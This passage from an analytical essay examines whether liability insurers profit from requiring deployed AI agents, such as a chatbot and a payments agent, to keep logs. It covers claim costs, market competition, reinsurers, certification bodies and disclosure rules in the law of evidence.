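The result for the chatbot depends heavily on how many claims are unfounded. With the other figures unchanged, logging becomes profitable when more than 52% of claims are unfounded. It also becomes profitable if courts hold the lack of a log against the company. If European judges' presumptions raised the cost of a genuine claim to $60,000 even without a log, keeping one would no longer add to liability payments, and logging would produce a net gain of $1,300.

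The payments agent's result depends more on the customer's size. A small business with a quarter of the claims would bring gains of only about $2,100, less than the $4,000 compliance cost. An insurer might sensibly require full traces from large customers and accept payment records from small ones.

Logging could also bring in new customers. Xu and colleagues treat a deployment as insurable when the buyer values the cover at least as much as it costs to provide, including expected claims, a charge for extreme losses, administration and controls. If cover for a payments agent costs $42,000 to provide and the buyer will pay only $40,000, there is no sale. Logging would reduce the cost to $37,600, a saving of $4,400 after compliance costs, and the insurer could then sell the policy.

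An insurer's calculation can differ from society's. The $3,500 of added payments for the chatbot is a cost to the insurer, but it goes to people the chatbot really harmed, so a government deciding whether to require logs shouldn't count it as a loss as the insurer does.

### Competition over terms

Competition should in principle encourage logging for the payments agent. An insurer that requires logs can make the customer up to $4,400 a year better off after compliance costs, and take business from rivals that don't.

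But insurance markets go through soft periods, when insurers have plenty of capital and cut prices and relax terms to win customers. A rival might offer the payments company 15% off a $40,000 premium without asking for logs, and the careful insurer couldn't match that $6,000 discount without losing money. The rival may be charging too little, but neither company will find out until the claims arrive. Trout and colleagues warn that such competition leaves underwriters with little power to demand precautions, and that prices rise more sharply once the losses come in.

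Terms can tighten again after heavy losses. Schwarcz and colleagues did their interviews during and just after the ransomware wave, when cyber cover was harder to get. One insurer had drafted a policy term requiring customers to hand over all reports by outside investigators, but was not yet pushing customers to accept it. Some interviewees also thought customers who resisted sharing such information might be riskier than average.

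Strict insurers might do well enough to resist the pressure. Trout and colleagues report that among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States, the gap in loss ratios between the best-performing quarter of groups and the worst grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They take this as evidence that careful underwriting pays, but the evidence is weak. Ranking insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and a year of very large claims could widen it through luck alone. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers did well every year because they demanded more of their customers.

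### Who could impose a common rule?

A common logging rule would stop customers from changing insurer to avoid logs. Competing insurers can't simply agree on one, because competition law limits agreements over the terms they offer. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators take the lead instead.

Reinsurers could refuse to reinsure insurers that don't require logs, and AI insurers would find that hard to ignore if they relied on reinsurance as heavily as cyber insurers do. But a reinsurer that pays part of every liability claim also pays part of the extra cost when a log helps the claimant. In the chatbot example, a common logging rule would remove the $600 of lost business but still leave a net loss of $1,600. And if one reinsurer turned an insurer away for not requiring logs, a more lenient competitor could take its business.

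A certification body could write one set of logging requirements that many insurers accept. Customers would not have to produce different evidence for each insurer, and they could keep using the same logs after switching insurers. The requirements would still be voluntary, and the body could have the same incentive to be lenient that AIUC has.

Large customers may be better placed than insurers to demand logs where liability is involved. A bank that buys a customer-service agent can require the supplier to keep logs and hand them over after an accident. Evidence that the supplier was at fault would help the bank if it ever made a claim against the supplier, though the same evidence could cost the supplier's insurer money. Governments can make the same demand when they buy agents, and many suppliers would find it easier to keep logs for all their customers than only for those that insist.

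The state can also bind businesses that have no insurance, and it can change the law of evidence. Schwarcz and colleagues would keep investigations of cyberattacks confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, but require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for AI agents could let a company's engineers discuss frankly why an agent failed, while still giving the injured customer the trace. Liability insurers might pay more on genuine claims, and they couldn't avoid this by dropping their own logging requirement. But they could raise premiums to cover the cost without losing customers to a rival that didn't require logs.
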